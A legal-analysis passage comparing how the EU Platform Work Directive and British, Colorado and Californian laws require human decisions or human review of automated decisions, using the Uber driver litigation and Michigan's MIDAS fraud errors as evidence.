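The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers people who get work through apps, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number in the EU at about 43 million. Software often offers these people jobs, sets their pay, rates their work and shuts them out of the app, and some never deal with a human manager. The directive requires humans to oversee this software and to make certain decisions themselves. These duties are in separate provisions, which makes the dignity and safety rationales unusually easy to tell apart.

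The EU adopted the directive under two of its powers, one over working conditions and one over data protection, and the preamble states that neither aim is secondary. The two powers affect who gets which protection, although they do not correspond exactly to safety and dignity. The data-protection rules cover everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed, while the health and safety rules cover only people in an employment relationship, whom the directive calls "platform workers".

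### Four sets of duties

| Provision | Who acts | When | For whom | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and evaluation, Article 10(1)–(4) | Trained staff, with workers' representatives involved in the evaluation | Continuously, with an evaluation at least every two years | Everyone working through the platform | Safety |
| Human decision, Article 10(5) | A human being | When the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account | The person who would lose access | Mainly the strong dignitary form |
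| Explanation and review, Article 11 | A contact person, then whoever reviews the decision | After the decision | The person affected, unless they count as a business user | Weak dignitary form, with some safety value |
| Health and safety, Article 12 | The platform, in consultation with workers | Before harm occurs | Employees only | Safety |

The first four paragraphs of Article 10 concern patterns in automated decisions. Platforms must evaluate how these decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, they must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or discontinuing the system. They must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, the directive also protects these staff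 from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. This protection is useful because an overseer who keeps overriding the software may cost the platform money.

Article 12 deals with safety in the everyday sense. It requires platforms to assess the risk of accidents and stress, take preventive measures and avoid putting undue pressure on workers. Suppose a delivery app shortens its target times until couriers start running red lights. Article 12 would apply, whereas a right to human review would not help because no courier has received a decision to contest. Although Article 12 is the directive's clearest safety provision, it does not require a human to take part in any decision. The platform could comply by having the software allow more time.

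The restriction to employees follows from EU labour law, which generally gives health and safety rights to workers. It is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a self-employed courier faces the same traffic. It may also protect some people who work through an app but not others who work through the same one. In January 2026, according to the EU research agency Eurofound, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees. The directive makes employment easier to prove. Where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, it presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise.

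### A human decision without exceptions

Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or to do them equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being", so no such decision may take effect until a human has made it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions.

According to the preamble, people who depend on a platform for work often cannot refuse its terms without harming their position, so the law cannot assume that they consent freely. The lack of a consent exception is therefore compatible with a claim that belongs to the worker. Without this explanation, it might suggest a safety purpose, since people can usually waive protections that exist for their own benefit.

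The duty's trigger is better evidence that its purpose is to protect dignity. As with Article 22, the duty depends on what the person stands to lose, regardless of how often the software is wrong. The preamble justifies it by the "serious impact" of such decisions, without mentioning dignity there, so it could still be read as extra caution where errors do serious harm. But Article 10(5) also has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, software may not suspend the driver's account by itself, so the platform needs someone on duty to do it. If the drafters had been concerned only with preventing harm, they would probably have let the software suspend the account first and had a human check the decision afterwards.

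Under Article 11, any worker affected by a decision that an automated system took or supported can obtain an explanation and discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also request a review and must receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

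These rights apply even if a human made the decision with the software's help, whereas Article 22 gives no right to contest such a decision. A driver covered by the directive can therefore have a human make the decision and also complain to a human about it. The directive also requires every platform to carry out a data protection impact assessment. It therefore comes close to what Lazcoz and de Hert wanted for the GDPR, which was for organisational duties to support an individual right.

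### Uber's risk team in Kraków

A group of drivers had already tested how well the GDPR alone protects people in this position. Most were British and one was Portuguese. Their union, the ADCU, explained that they sued in Amsterdam because Uber and its rival Ola controlled their data from the Netherlands.

One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) puts their number at four. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber called the decisions final and said the accounts could not be reactivated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody at Uber had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side, and the drivers lost significant income. They argued that the decisions were solely automated and therefore breached Article 22.

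Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention, as the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the judges held that Uber had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions were therefore solely automated, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains.

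The judges wanted evidence of what the staff had done, but Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. An investigator could exercise real judgment without calling the driver, for instance by studying his trips carefully. But the accused driver often knows the innocent explanation, and someone who never asks is likely to miss it. The court in effect treated the lack of a hearing as evidence that nobody had really judged the case, which brings the two forms of the dignitary argument closer together.

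Uber's requirement that two employees agree was not enough, because both worked from the same fraud signal and protocols, so the second check was hardly independent.

The other two cases were mainly about information. WageIndicator reports that drivers in the Ola case asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. The District Court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision, which was the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests in all three appeals. Enforcement took longer, and Eurofound reports that Uber incurred a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023 for not complying.

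In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a much larger sanction, fining Uber €824.99 million. The French authority, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, describes in *Automated decisions* (2026) a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low ratings. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed the fine.

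### How the directive answers the Amsterdam problem

Under the directive, Uber would have had to give the four drivers written reasons on the day they lost their accounts, a designated contact to discuss those reasons with, and a reply to any request for review. These duties would have applied even if Uber had proved that the Kraków team's work was meaningful. Courts can also order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, so drivers could ask for records of how long the team spent on each file and how often it rejected the software's flags.

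Article 10(5) is less complete. It expressly covers temporary suspensions, so the automatic blocks behind the 2026 fine would clearly breach it. But it does not define what a human must do to "take" a decision. The directive requires the overseers and the contact person to have competence, training and authority, but does not repeat these requirements for the employee who closes an account. A platform could therefore argue that clicking "confirm" is enough. Courts should reject this argument, because someone who confirms a result without considering it has not decided anything. The Amsterdam ruling shows what evidence courts might ask for, but it would have been safer to write that test into the article.

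### One driver loses his account

Suppose a bridge closes for repairs, but a ride-hailing platform's map still shows it as open. A driver takes the long way round for several days, and the fraud software flags him for inflating his fares.

The software is not allowed to suspend the driver. On 1 March an employee looks at the flagged trips, finds them suspicious and suspends his account. The driver receives written reasons that day, so he knows which trips are in question. He calls the contact person and explains about the bridge. The contact person must be competent to discuss the decision, but the directive does not clearly give them the power to reverse it.

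On 10 March the driver formally requests a review. The platform has until 24 March to reply, and the directive does not lift the suspension while he waits. If he normally earns €700 a week, he will have lost about €2,300 by that date. The deadlines are also poorly coordinated, because the platform must correct a decision that infringes someone's rights within two weeks of making it. Here that means by 15 March, nine days before the reply is due.

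The duty to correct a decision also applies only if the decision infringes a person's rights, so a mistake alone is not enough. A false finding of fraud probably infringes those rights, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If correction is impossible, the platform owes compensation.

Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its paragraph on review only requires "the platform" to review the decision and reply. The preamble refers to human review, so a court would probably require a person to do the review, but the text does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended the account.

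If the driver had inflated his fares, the review would uphold the suspension, but he would still be entitled to the human decision, the reasons and the reply. Articles 10(5) and 11 therefore fit the dignity rationale.

### One fault suspends 500 drivers

Now suppose the same outdated map leads the software to flag 500 drivers in two weeks. Twenty employees review 25 cases each and suspend all of the drivers, because each file looks suspicious on its own. If the employees genuinely considered each case, the platform has complied with Article 10(5) every time, even though all 500 suspensions resulted from the outdated map.

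Individual review catches only some of the errors. If 50 of the 500 suspended drivers ask for a review and all of them succeed, the other 450 remain suspended. Article 11 also requires the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, so even one successful complaint should lead it to correct the map. An individual right to review can therefore also improve safety somewhat, provided the reviewer recognises that the same fault affected other drivers.

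The oversight duty in Article 10(1) is better suited to finding the fault. Someone watching the totals would see that the platform has suspended 500 drivers in two weeks instead of the usual 20, and that nearly all 500 drove near the same bridge. That person can act without a complaint and must have the authority to override the decisions. The platform must then fix the system or stop using it.

The main weakness is that the directive requires an evaluation only every two years and does not specify how often anyone must look at the system in between. A platform that did little more than the evaluation could miss the fault for many months. After an evaluation, the platform must avoid such decisions "in the future", but that duty does not by itself restore the 450 accounts. The best basis for restoring them is Article 11(3), which requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe people's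 rights and does not make this depend on a request. On that reading, once the oversight staff find the fault, the platform must restore the accounts of drivers who never complained, because each driver has an individual right to the correction. Drivers who count as business users fall outside Article 11 and must rely on a separate EU regulation on fairness for businesses that use online platforms.

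An evaluation can also reveal discrimination that no driver could detect from his own suspension, for example if most of the people who use the bridge belong to one ethnic group. Such discrimination may be hard to measure, because the directive bars platforms from using their automated systems to infer anyone's ethnic origin. Evaluators may need to ask drivers to volunteer this information, and the workers' representatives could help.

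### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries the day before: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. About half of the remaining countries were debating bills. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft in the autumn, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

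The delay matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country passes a law implementing it, drivers have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The Amsterdam litigants had to appeal to show under the GDPR that Uber's human review was not meaningful.

The public argument over transposition has been more about employment status than human oversight. Stawiska reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, and the German upper house wants food-delivery platforms to employ couriers directly instead of using subcontractors. Subcontracting also affects oversight, because a courier may not know whether the subcontractor or the platform shut her out. The directive requires states to give her the same protection in either case.

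The dispute most relevant to the oversight rules is over which decisions need a human. In a Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR by using software alone to set drivers' pay and allocate rides, according to a court document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. The directive gives drivers a right to an explanation of such decisions but does not expressly require a human to make them. Waiting for an employee to assign every ride would be impractical, but thousands of small automated decisions may affect a driver's income as much as a short suspension does. Drivers could argue that some of these decisions restrict access to work or cause "equivalent detriment", so a human must make them under Article 10(5).

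### The six questions for the two kinds of duty

| Question | Duties concerning the system: Articles 10(1)–(4) and 12 | Duties concerning one person's case: Articles 10(5) and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke the duty? | Mainly authorities and workers' representatives | The affected person, or a representative acting for them |
| What triggers it? | The use of automated systems to manage people | A decision about a person; only the most harmful decisions require a human to take them |
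| When does the human act? | Throughout the system's use, with an evaluation at least every two years | At the moment of decision, then on request afterwards |
| What must the human be able to do? | Spot patterns, override decisions, and have the system changed or discontinued | Decide the case, explain the decision, and reconsider it |
| Can the affected person waive it? | No | Not the human decision, though they need not ask for an explanation or review |
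| Would it survive proof that the machine is more accurate? | Yes, because an accurate system can still discriminate or endanger workers | Yes, since no exception depends on accuracy |
| Rationale it supports | Safety | Dignitary in both forms, with some safety value |

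## Appeals to a human in British, Colorado and Californian law

The EU's platform directive requires a human to decide before a driver loses an account. Britain, Colorado and California mostly let a machine decide first, then offer human review to people who object. This is much cheaper because an organisation needs reviewers only for those who ask, but it does little for someone who does not want to be judged by a machine at all.

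Not all of these rights are available yet. Britain's new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Colorado's law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions both start to apply on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A separate Californian law, in force since January 2025, requires a clinician to decide before a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

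### Britain's move from restriction to safeguards

After Brexit, Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR's Article 22, with the same exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. For ordinary personal data, organisations no longer need one of those exceptions. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency while keeping safeguards against unfairness and discrimination. The reform goes further than the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which would have kept the three exceptions and widened one of them.

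A British bank can therefore let a model refuse the woman whose income fell while she cared for a sick parent, even if a loan officer could easily have made the decision. Under Article 22C, the bank must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards closely follow the old Article 22(3). Britain has thus dropped most of its legal support for the strong dignitary form but kept its support for the weak form.

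Article 22C requires "human intervention" without saying that it must be meaningful, although the Act uses that word elsewhere. A bank might therefore argue that a quick look at the file is enough. Courts should reject this argument, because the right to contest a decision is worth little if the reviewer does not consider the objection.

### Where Britain still restricts machine decisions

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data. Article 22B forbids organisations to fully automate a significant decision that relies even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data the decision relies on. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest recognised in law.

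Article 22B also bans solely automated decisions when an organisation relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. This ban has no exceptions, even when the person consents.

The rule on sensitive data seems to protect privacy and equality more than any claim to a human judge, although it looks like a remnant of the strong dignitary form. The rule depends on the kind of data used, but judging an applicant by machine treats her as an object just as much when the machine uses her postcode as when it uses her medical records. Medical records are different because their misuse can expose her private life or lead to discrimination.

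### What Britain counts as meaningful involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. This is close to the question in SCHUFA, which does not bind British courts because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. If a loan officer follows a credit score in almost every case, the bank will find it harder to show that the officer's involvement was meaningful.

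Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring whether a given kind of human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. The regulations could require reviewers to read the whole file. They could also declare that a brief check is enough, which would remove the safeguards in Article 22C from people whose decisions received one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* summarises its approach as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In its older guidance on AI, the ICO already expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to depart from it. Such guidance adds the detail that Article 22A lacks, but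 regulations under Article 22D would override it.

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government innovation office and a law firm, recommends that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. It also points out that human review has two roles in British law, as a test of whether a decision is solely automated and as something organisations must provide. These roles can conflict, as they could under the old Article 22, because a bank that meaningfully involves a loan officer at the start no longer has to offer the applicant human review afterwards.

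### Police and intelligence services

Section 80 sets different rules for the police. They must provide safeguards only for decisions with an adverse effect, whereas the general rules cover any significant effect, good or bad. The police may also withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

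A suspect in that position may never learn that a machine made a decision about him. The officer who reconsiders the decision therefore cannot give him a hearing, but can still notice that the software has confused the suspect with somebody else. This duty serves safety and, unlike an ordinary appeal, does not depend on a request.

For the intelligence services, a decision counts as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rule therefore apparently doesn't apply if an analyst could have stepped in but never looked at the case.

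### Colorado's exception for life and safety

Colorado's first AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, required businesses to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also gave consumers who received an adverse decision the right to correct wrong personal data and to appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if that was technically feasible.

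The Act made an exception where an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, including where delay might put the consumer's life or safety at risk. It therefore put safety before dignity where hearing the consumer conflicted with keeping her safe.

The clause concerned only the consumer's own life or safety, not anyone else's. Few cases for it come to mind, because an adverse decision usually refuses something, and postponing a refusal seldom endangers the person refused. The exception would matter mainly if waiting for an appeal kept the consumer from a better option. For example, software might turn a patient away from one clinic and refer her to another that can treat her today. If she stays to appeal the first clinic's decision, she may get treatment too late.

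Even then, the clinic could warn her and let her choose. Under the clause, the business could withhold the appeal if it was not in her best interest, even if she wanted it. This makes sense for an unconscious patient, but for one who understands the risk, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hearing is hers to claim or decline.

### How Colorado replaced the Act

The exception never had practical effect. Legislators postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that it also faced a federal lawsuit and strong criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first law had been "pretty aggressive".

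Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the 2024 Act will not take effect. The repeal starts only on 1 January 2027, six months after the Act's duties were due to begin, but the attorney general, who alone could have enforced them, said he would not do so in the meantime. In December 2026, Coloradans therefore have no appeal they can rely on under the 2024 Act or its replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the replacement, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as its starting date.

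Colorado's replacement law omits the original AI Act's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains. The campaign group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado thus dropped most of the duties that served the safety rationale but kept individuals' right to human review, the provision closest to the dignity rationale.

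The new right arises after an "adverse outcome", meaning that the consumer loses or fails to get something, or gets it on materially worse terms, in areas such as jobs, education, housing, lending and public benefits. The business must explain the decision within 30 days. The consumer can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the business must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new Act drops the 2024 Act's exception to the appeal for the consumer's own life and safety, but allows the business's costs to limit the review.

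The new right is broader than the British one in one respect. It applies whenever an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A loan officer's involvement does not by itself remove the right. An applicant could still ask for a review if the officer refused her because of her score.

The Act also defines the reviewer's job in much more detail than British law does. The reviewer must:

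- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- know the output's intended use, main limitations, types of input and principal factors;
- not "default to the system output".

The last requirement concerns what the reviewer does, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias.

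The Act has wide exclusions. Hospitals and health insurers covered by federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers. The Act covers work only where there is or may be an employment relationship, so a ride-hailing driver who works as a contractor has no right to review. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. This may leave out people whom software wrongly suspects of fraud, although the Uber drivers' case showed that they have an especially strong reason to want a hearing.

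A consumer also cannot sue a business that ignores her request. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's right to human review, and he decides whether to do so. Until 2030, he must usually give the business 60 days to correct a violation before acting.

### How a Colorado reviewer would work

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require, when feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the business would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review.

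That last ban could serve dignity, by ensuring that a human judges the appeal, or safety, by preventing a second program from reinforcing the first one's errors. But it would also rule out software that helps the reviewer find mistakes, and so make review less accurate.

The draft defines a meaningful review as one that "could change" the adverse outcome and describes two main kinds. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it corrected and rerun the decision. If the system lacked an important fact or used the wrong factors, or if the case was unusual, the reviewer would probably need to look at the person's own evidence.

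Two examples in the draft show how much this choice matters. In one, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she will not pay her rent. The software counted past violations of her rental agreement but not the investigations that cleared her of some of them. Checking the software would not add this missing information, so the reviewer must consider what she sends. In the other example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the system worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold.

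The loan applicant would probably get the first kind of review, since the bank's model had no information about why her income had dropped. For the shop's customer, someone checks the software but does not consider her circumstances. If the threshold is fixed, hearing her out might change nothing, but on the weak dignitary view she should still have the chance to speak. The draft makes review depend on whether it might change the result, which brings the draft closer to the safety rationale than the statute's wording suggests.

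The draft also lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether that harm is reversible, the likely value of the evidence, the cost of the review and the size of the business. The list resembles the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court weighed a person's interest and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised that test at the time for neglecting dignity, and the same criticism applies to the draft. The draft partly addresses this by presuming that review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. A business could rebut the presumption by showing that review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

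Timing limits what the review can achieve. If a bank refuses a loan on 1 March 2027, it has until 31 March to explain why. If the applicant asks for a review on 31 March, the draft gives the bank until 15 May to answer. By then, someone else may have bought the house she wanted. Businesses would have to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. This helps a tenant who would otherwise have to move out, but it doesn't help the loan applicant, who still has no loan while the refusal is suspended.

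The department's revised draft of 6 October presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person and matched the outcome, and the decision-maker reviewed it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. Agreement alone is weak evidence, as it is under Article 22. But a business can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. It is fair to ask the business for this evidence because it has the records and the applicant does not.

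Crenshaw also argues that the human-review rule remains more prescriptive than the statute. He reports the department's assurance that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The attorney general is therefore unlikely to act if a single consumer doesn't get her review in early 2027.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The rules from California's privacy agency cover businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million and some smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

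The Californian rules apply when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

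This closely matches the European regulators' standard of authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data. As in Europe and Britain, the rules don't apply to a business that meets the standard at the start.

If the rules apply, the business must usually let people opt out of the automated decision and use an alternative process. It can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Opting out lets a person avoid the automated decision altogether, as the strong dignitary form requires. An appeal involves a human only after that decision has been made, so it satisfies at most the weak form.

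The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Many will probably prefer appeals, because mainly rejected applicants will use them, whereas anyone might opt out, including people the model would have approved. Applicants therefore have no dependable right to avoid the automated decision.

California also makes an exception that Article 22 would not allow. A business need not offer either option if it uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for an admission or hiring decision, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. For these decisions, evidence that the machine performs well removes the claim to human involvement. That is consistent with the safety rationale, but a job applicant who wanted to explain a gap in her career would have the same reason to want a hearing however accurate the software was on average.

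### Clinicians and health insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024, instead requires a clinician to make the initial decision, without the patient having to ask. Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Under the Act, software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A licensed physician or another health professional competent in the specific clinical issue must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

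Some features of this law seem to protect the patient's standing. A human must judge her case before any refusal, the insurer cannot rely on a prediction based only on data about other people, and the law makes no exception for software that outperforms clinicians.

But the qualifications the Act requires suggest that its aim is clinical accuracy. An insurer would break the law if it used a reviewer with no medical training, even one who telephoned every patient and gave them a careful hearing before refusing. It could comply by using a specialist who read the file and never spoke to the patient. The Act also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically to improve accuracy and reliability.

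The law makes no exception for software that is more accurate than clinicians. This is consistent with a safety purpose if legislators thought that clinicians would remain more accurate, or that nobody could yet prove otherwise. The law therefore mainly serves safety. It still gives the patient more human judgment than a right to appeal would, because a clinician has to consider her case even if she is too ill to appeal.

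### Reviewing only refusals

Colorado's right to appeal expressly covers only adverse outcomes. Outside policing, people in Britain can contest any significant decision, and California's rules cover both granting and denying a service. In practice the result is similar, because people who get what they wanted rarely appeal.

Wrong approvals can also do serious harm. A bank's model may approve a loan that the borrower cannot repay, and she may lose her home. Software at a care agency may clear an unqualified applicant to look after elderly people, who cannot appeal because the decision was not about them. If review were meant to prevent harm, it would have to cover these cases too.

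Errors are even harder to find when applicants compete for limited places. The August draft of Colorado's rules gives the example of an employer whose system chooses 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If the system chooses one of the ten by mistake, the applicant it ranked eleventh misses an interview she should have had. She can ask for a review, but a reviewer who reads only her file will find that the system scored her correctly, because the mistake is in the file of the applicant chosen in error, who has no reason to complain.

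The weak dignitary form explains the focus on refusals much better than the strong form does. A person who receives a loan has nothing to contest, so a hearing would add little. But if judgment by a machine treats a person as an object, as the strong form holds, it does so even when the machine approves her.

Safety can be a reason to concentrate human oversight on refusals when they are much more dangerous than approvals. Wrongly refusing a cancer treatment may lead to a patient's death, while wrongly approving one often mainly costs money, though unnecessary treatment can injure patients. This may justify the focus on refusals in California's health-insurance law, but that law requires a clinician for every such refusal, not just for those that patients challenge.

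### Waiting for the person to ask

Letting people choose whether to request a review also suits a claim that belongs to the individual. An applicant who has already found another loan may not want to explain her family's troubles to a bank, and forcing a hearing on her would show her no particular respect. The choice is meaningful only if she knows she has it, so all three general schemes require businesses to tell people about automated decisions.

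However, a faulty decision is just as harmful when the person affected does not appeal. They may not know that their record contains a mistake, or may lack the time, confidence or English to challenge it. Huq expected wealth and social class to predict who appeals better than the merits of their claims would. A reviewer who sees only the appeals therefore sees an unrepresentative sample of the errors, however many go uncorrected.

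A safety duty would require someone to review every case, or cases selected by risk or at random. The British police rule comes closer to this because it requires reconsideration when the suspect has had no chance to ask for it.

### The six questions for appeals and clinical review

| Question | Britain | Colorado, from January 2027 | California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | California's health-insurance law |
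|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke the duty? | The affected person | The affected person, but only the attorney general can enforce it | The affected person, though the business chooses between opt-out and appeal | Nobody needs to, as it binds insurers in every case |
| What triggers it? | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | An adverse outcome that an automated output materially influenced | A significant decision without human involvement | A refusal, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity |
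| When does the human act? | Afterwards, on request; at the moment of decision for some sensitive data | Afterwards, on request | In place of the machine after an opt-out, or afterwards on appeal | Before the refusal |
| What must the human be able to do? | Respond to the person's challenge; the Act gives little detail | Weigh the evidence and change the decision | Interpret the output, analyse relevant information and change the decision | Judge the specific clinical issue |
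| Can the affected person waive it? | Yes, by not asking; explicit consent can also lift the rule on sensitive data | Yes, by not asking | Yes, by not opting out or appealing | No |
| Would it survive proof that the machine is more accurate? | Yes | Yes, though the draft rules tie review to whether it could change the result | Not for some hiring and admissions tools; otherwise yes | Yes |
| Rationale it supports | Weak dignitary form | Weak dignitary form, with some safety value | Weak dignitary form, or the strong form if the business offers an opt-out | Mainly safety |

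## Evidence on what human review achieves

The laws described so far assume that human review does some good, but testing that assumption requires different evidence for safety and for dignity. The safety rationale depends on whether review reduces the number or severity of errors people suffer, and the dignity rationale on whether they get what they have a claim to, such as a chance to answer an accusation before someone who can act on their answer. Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused unemployed people of fraud, provides some evidence on both.

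### Counting Michigan's errors

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, MIDAS, decide fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's final count: it reversed 85 percent of the computer's findings that it reviewed, and 44 percent of those with human involvement. The well-known error rate of 93 percent for the computer comes from a partial count, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency had reviewed 22,427 findings and decided that 20,965 did not involve fraud. The final count covers many more of the computer's findings, so 85 percent is the fairer figure to compare with 44 percent.

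| Who made the finding | When the agency counted | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | December 2016 (partial) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | August 2017 (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | August 2017 (final) | 22,589 | 44% |

Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so these figures don't show that human involvement halved the error rate. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the second group as cases in which staff had also been in contact with the claimant. People who never answered the agency's questions were probably more common in the first group. Both groups leave out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed.

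Even a claim that a human was involved can be doubtful. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan examined the file of a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. An agency witness said a human examiner had made the findings against her, but the file was labeled as automatically processed, and the last steps had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

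According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The accusation of fraud was still false, and it carried a heavy penalty.

Another of the agency's reports, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why investigators got so many cases wrong. The agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement that it reviewed. In 72 percent of those reversals, the cause was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for two months and then lost her job would therefore seem to have earned wages while claiming benefits, and an investigator who used this method would repeat the computer's mistake.

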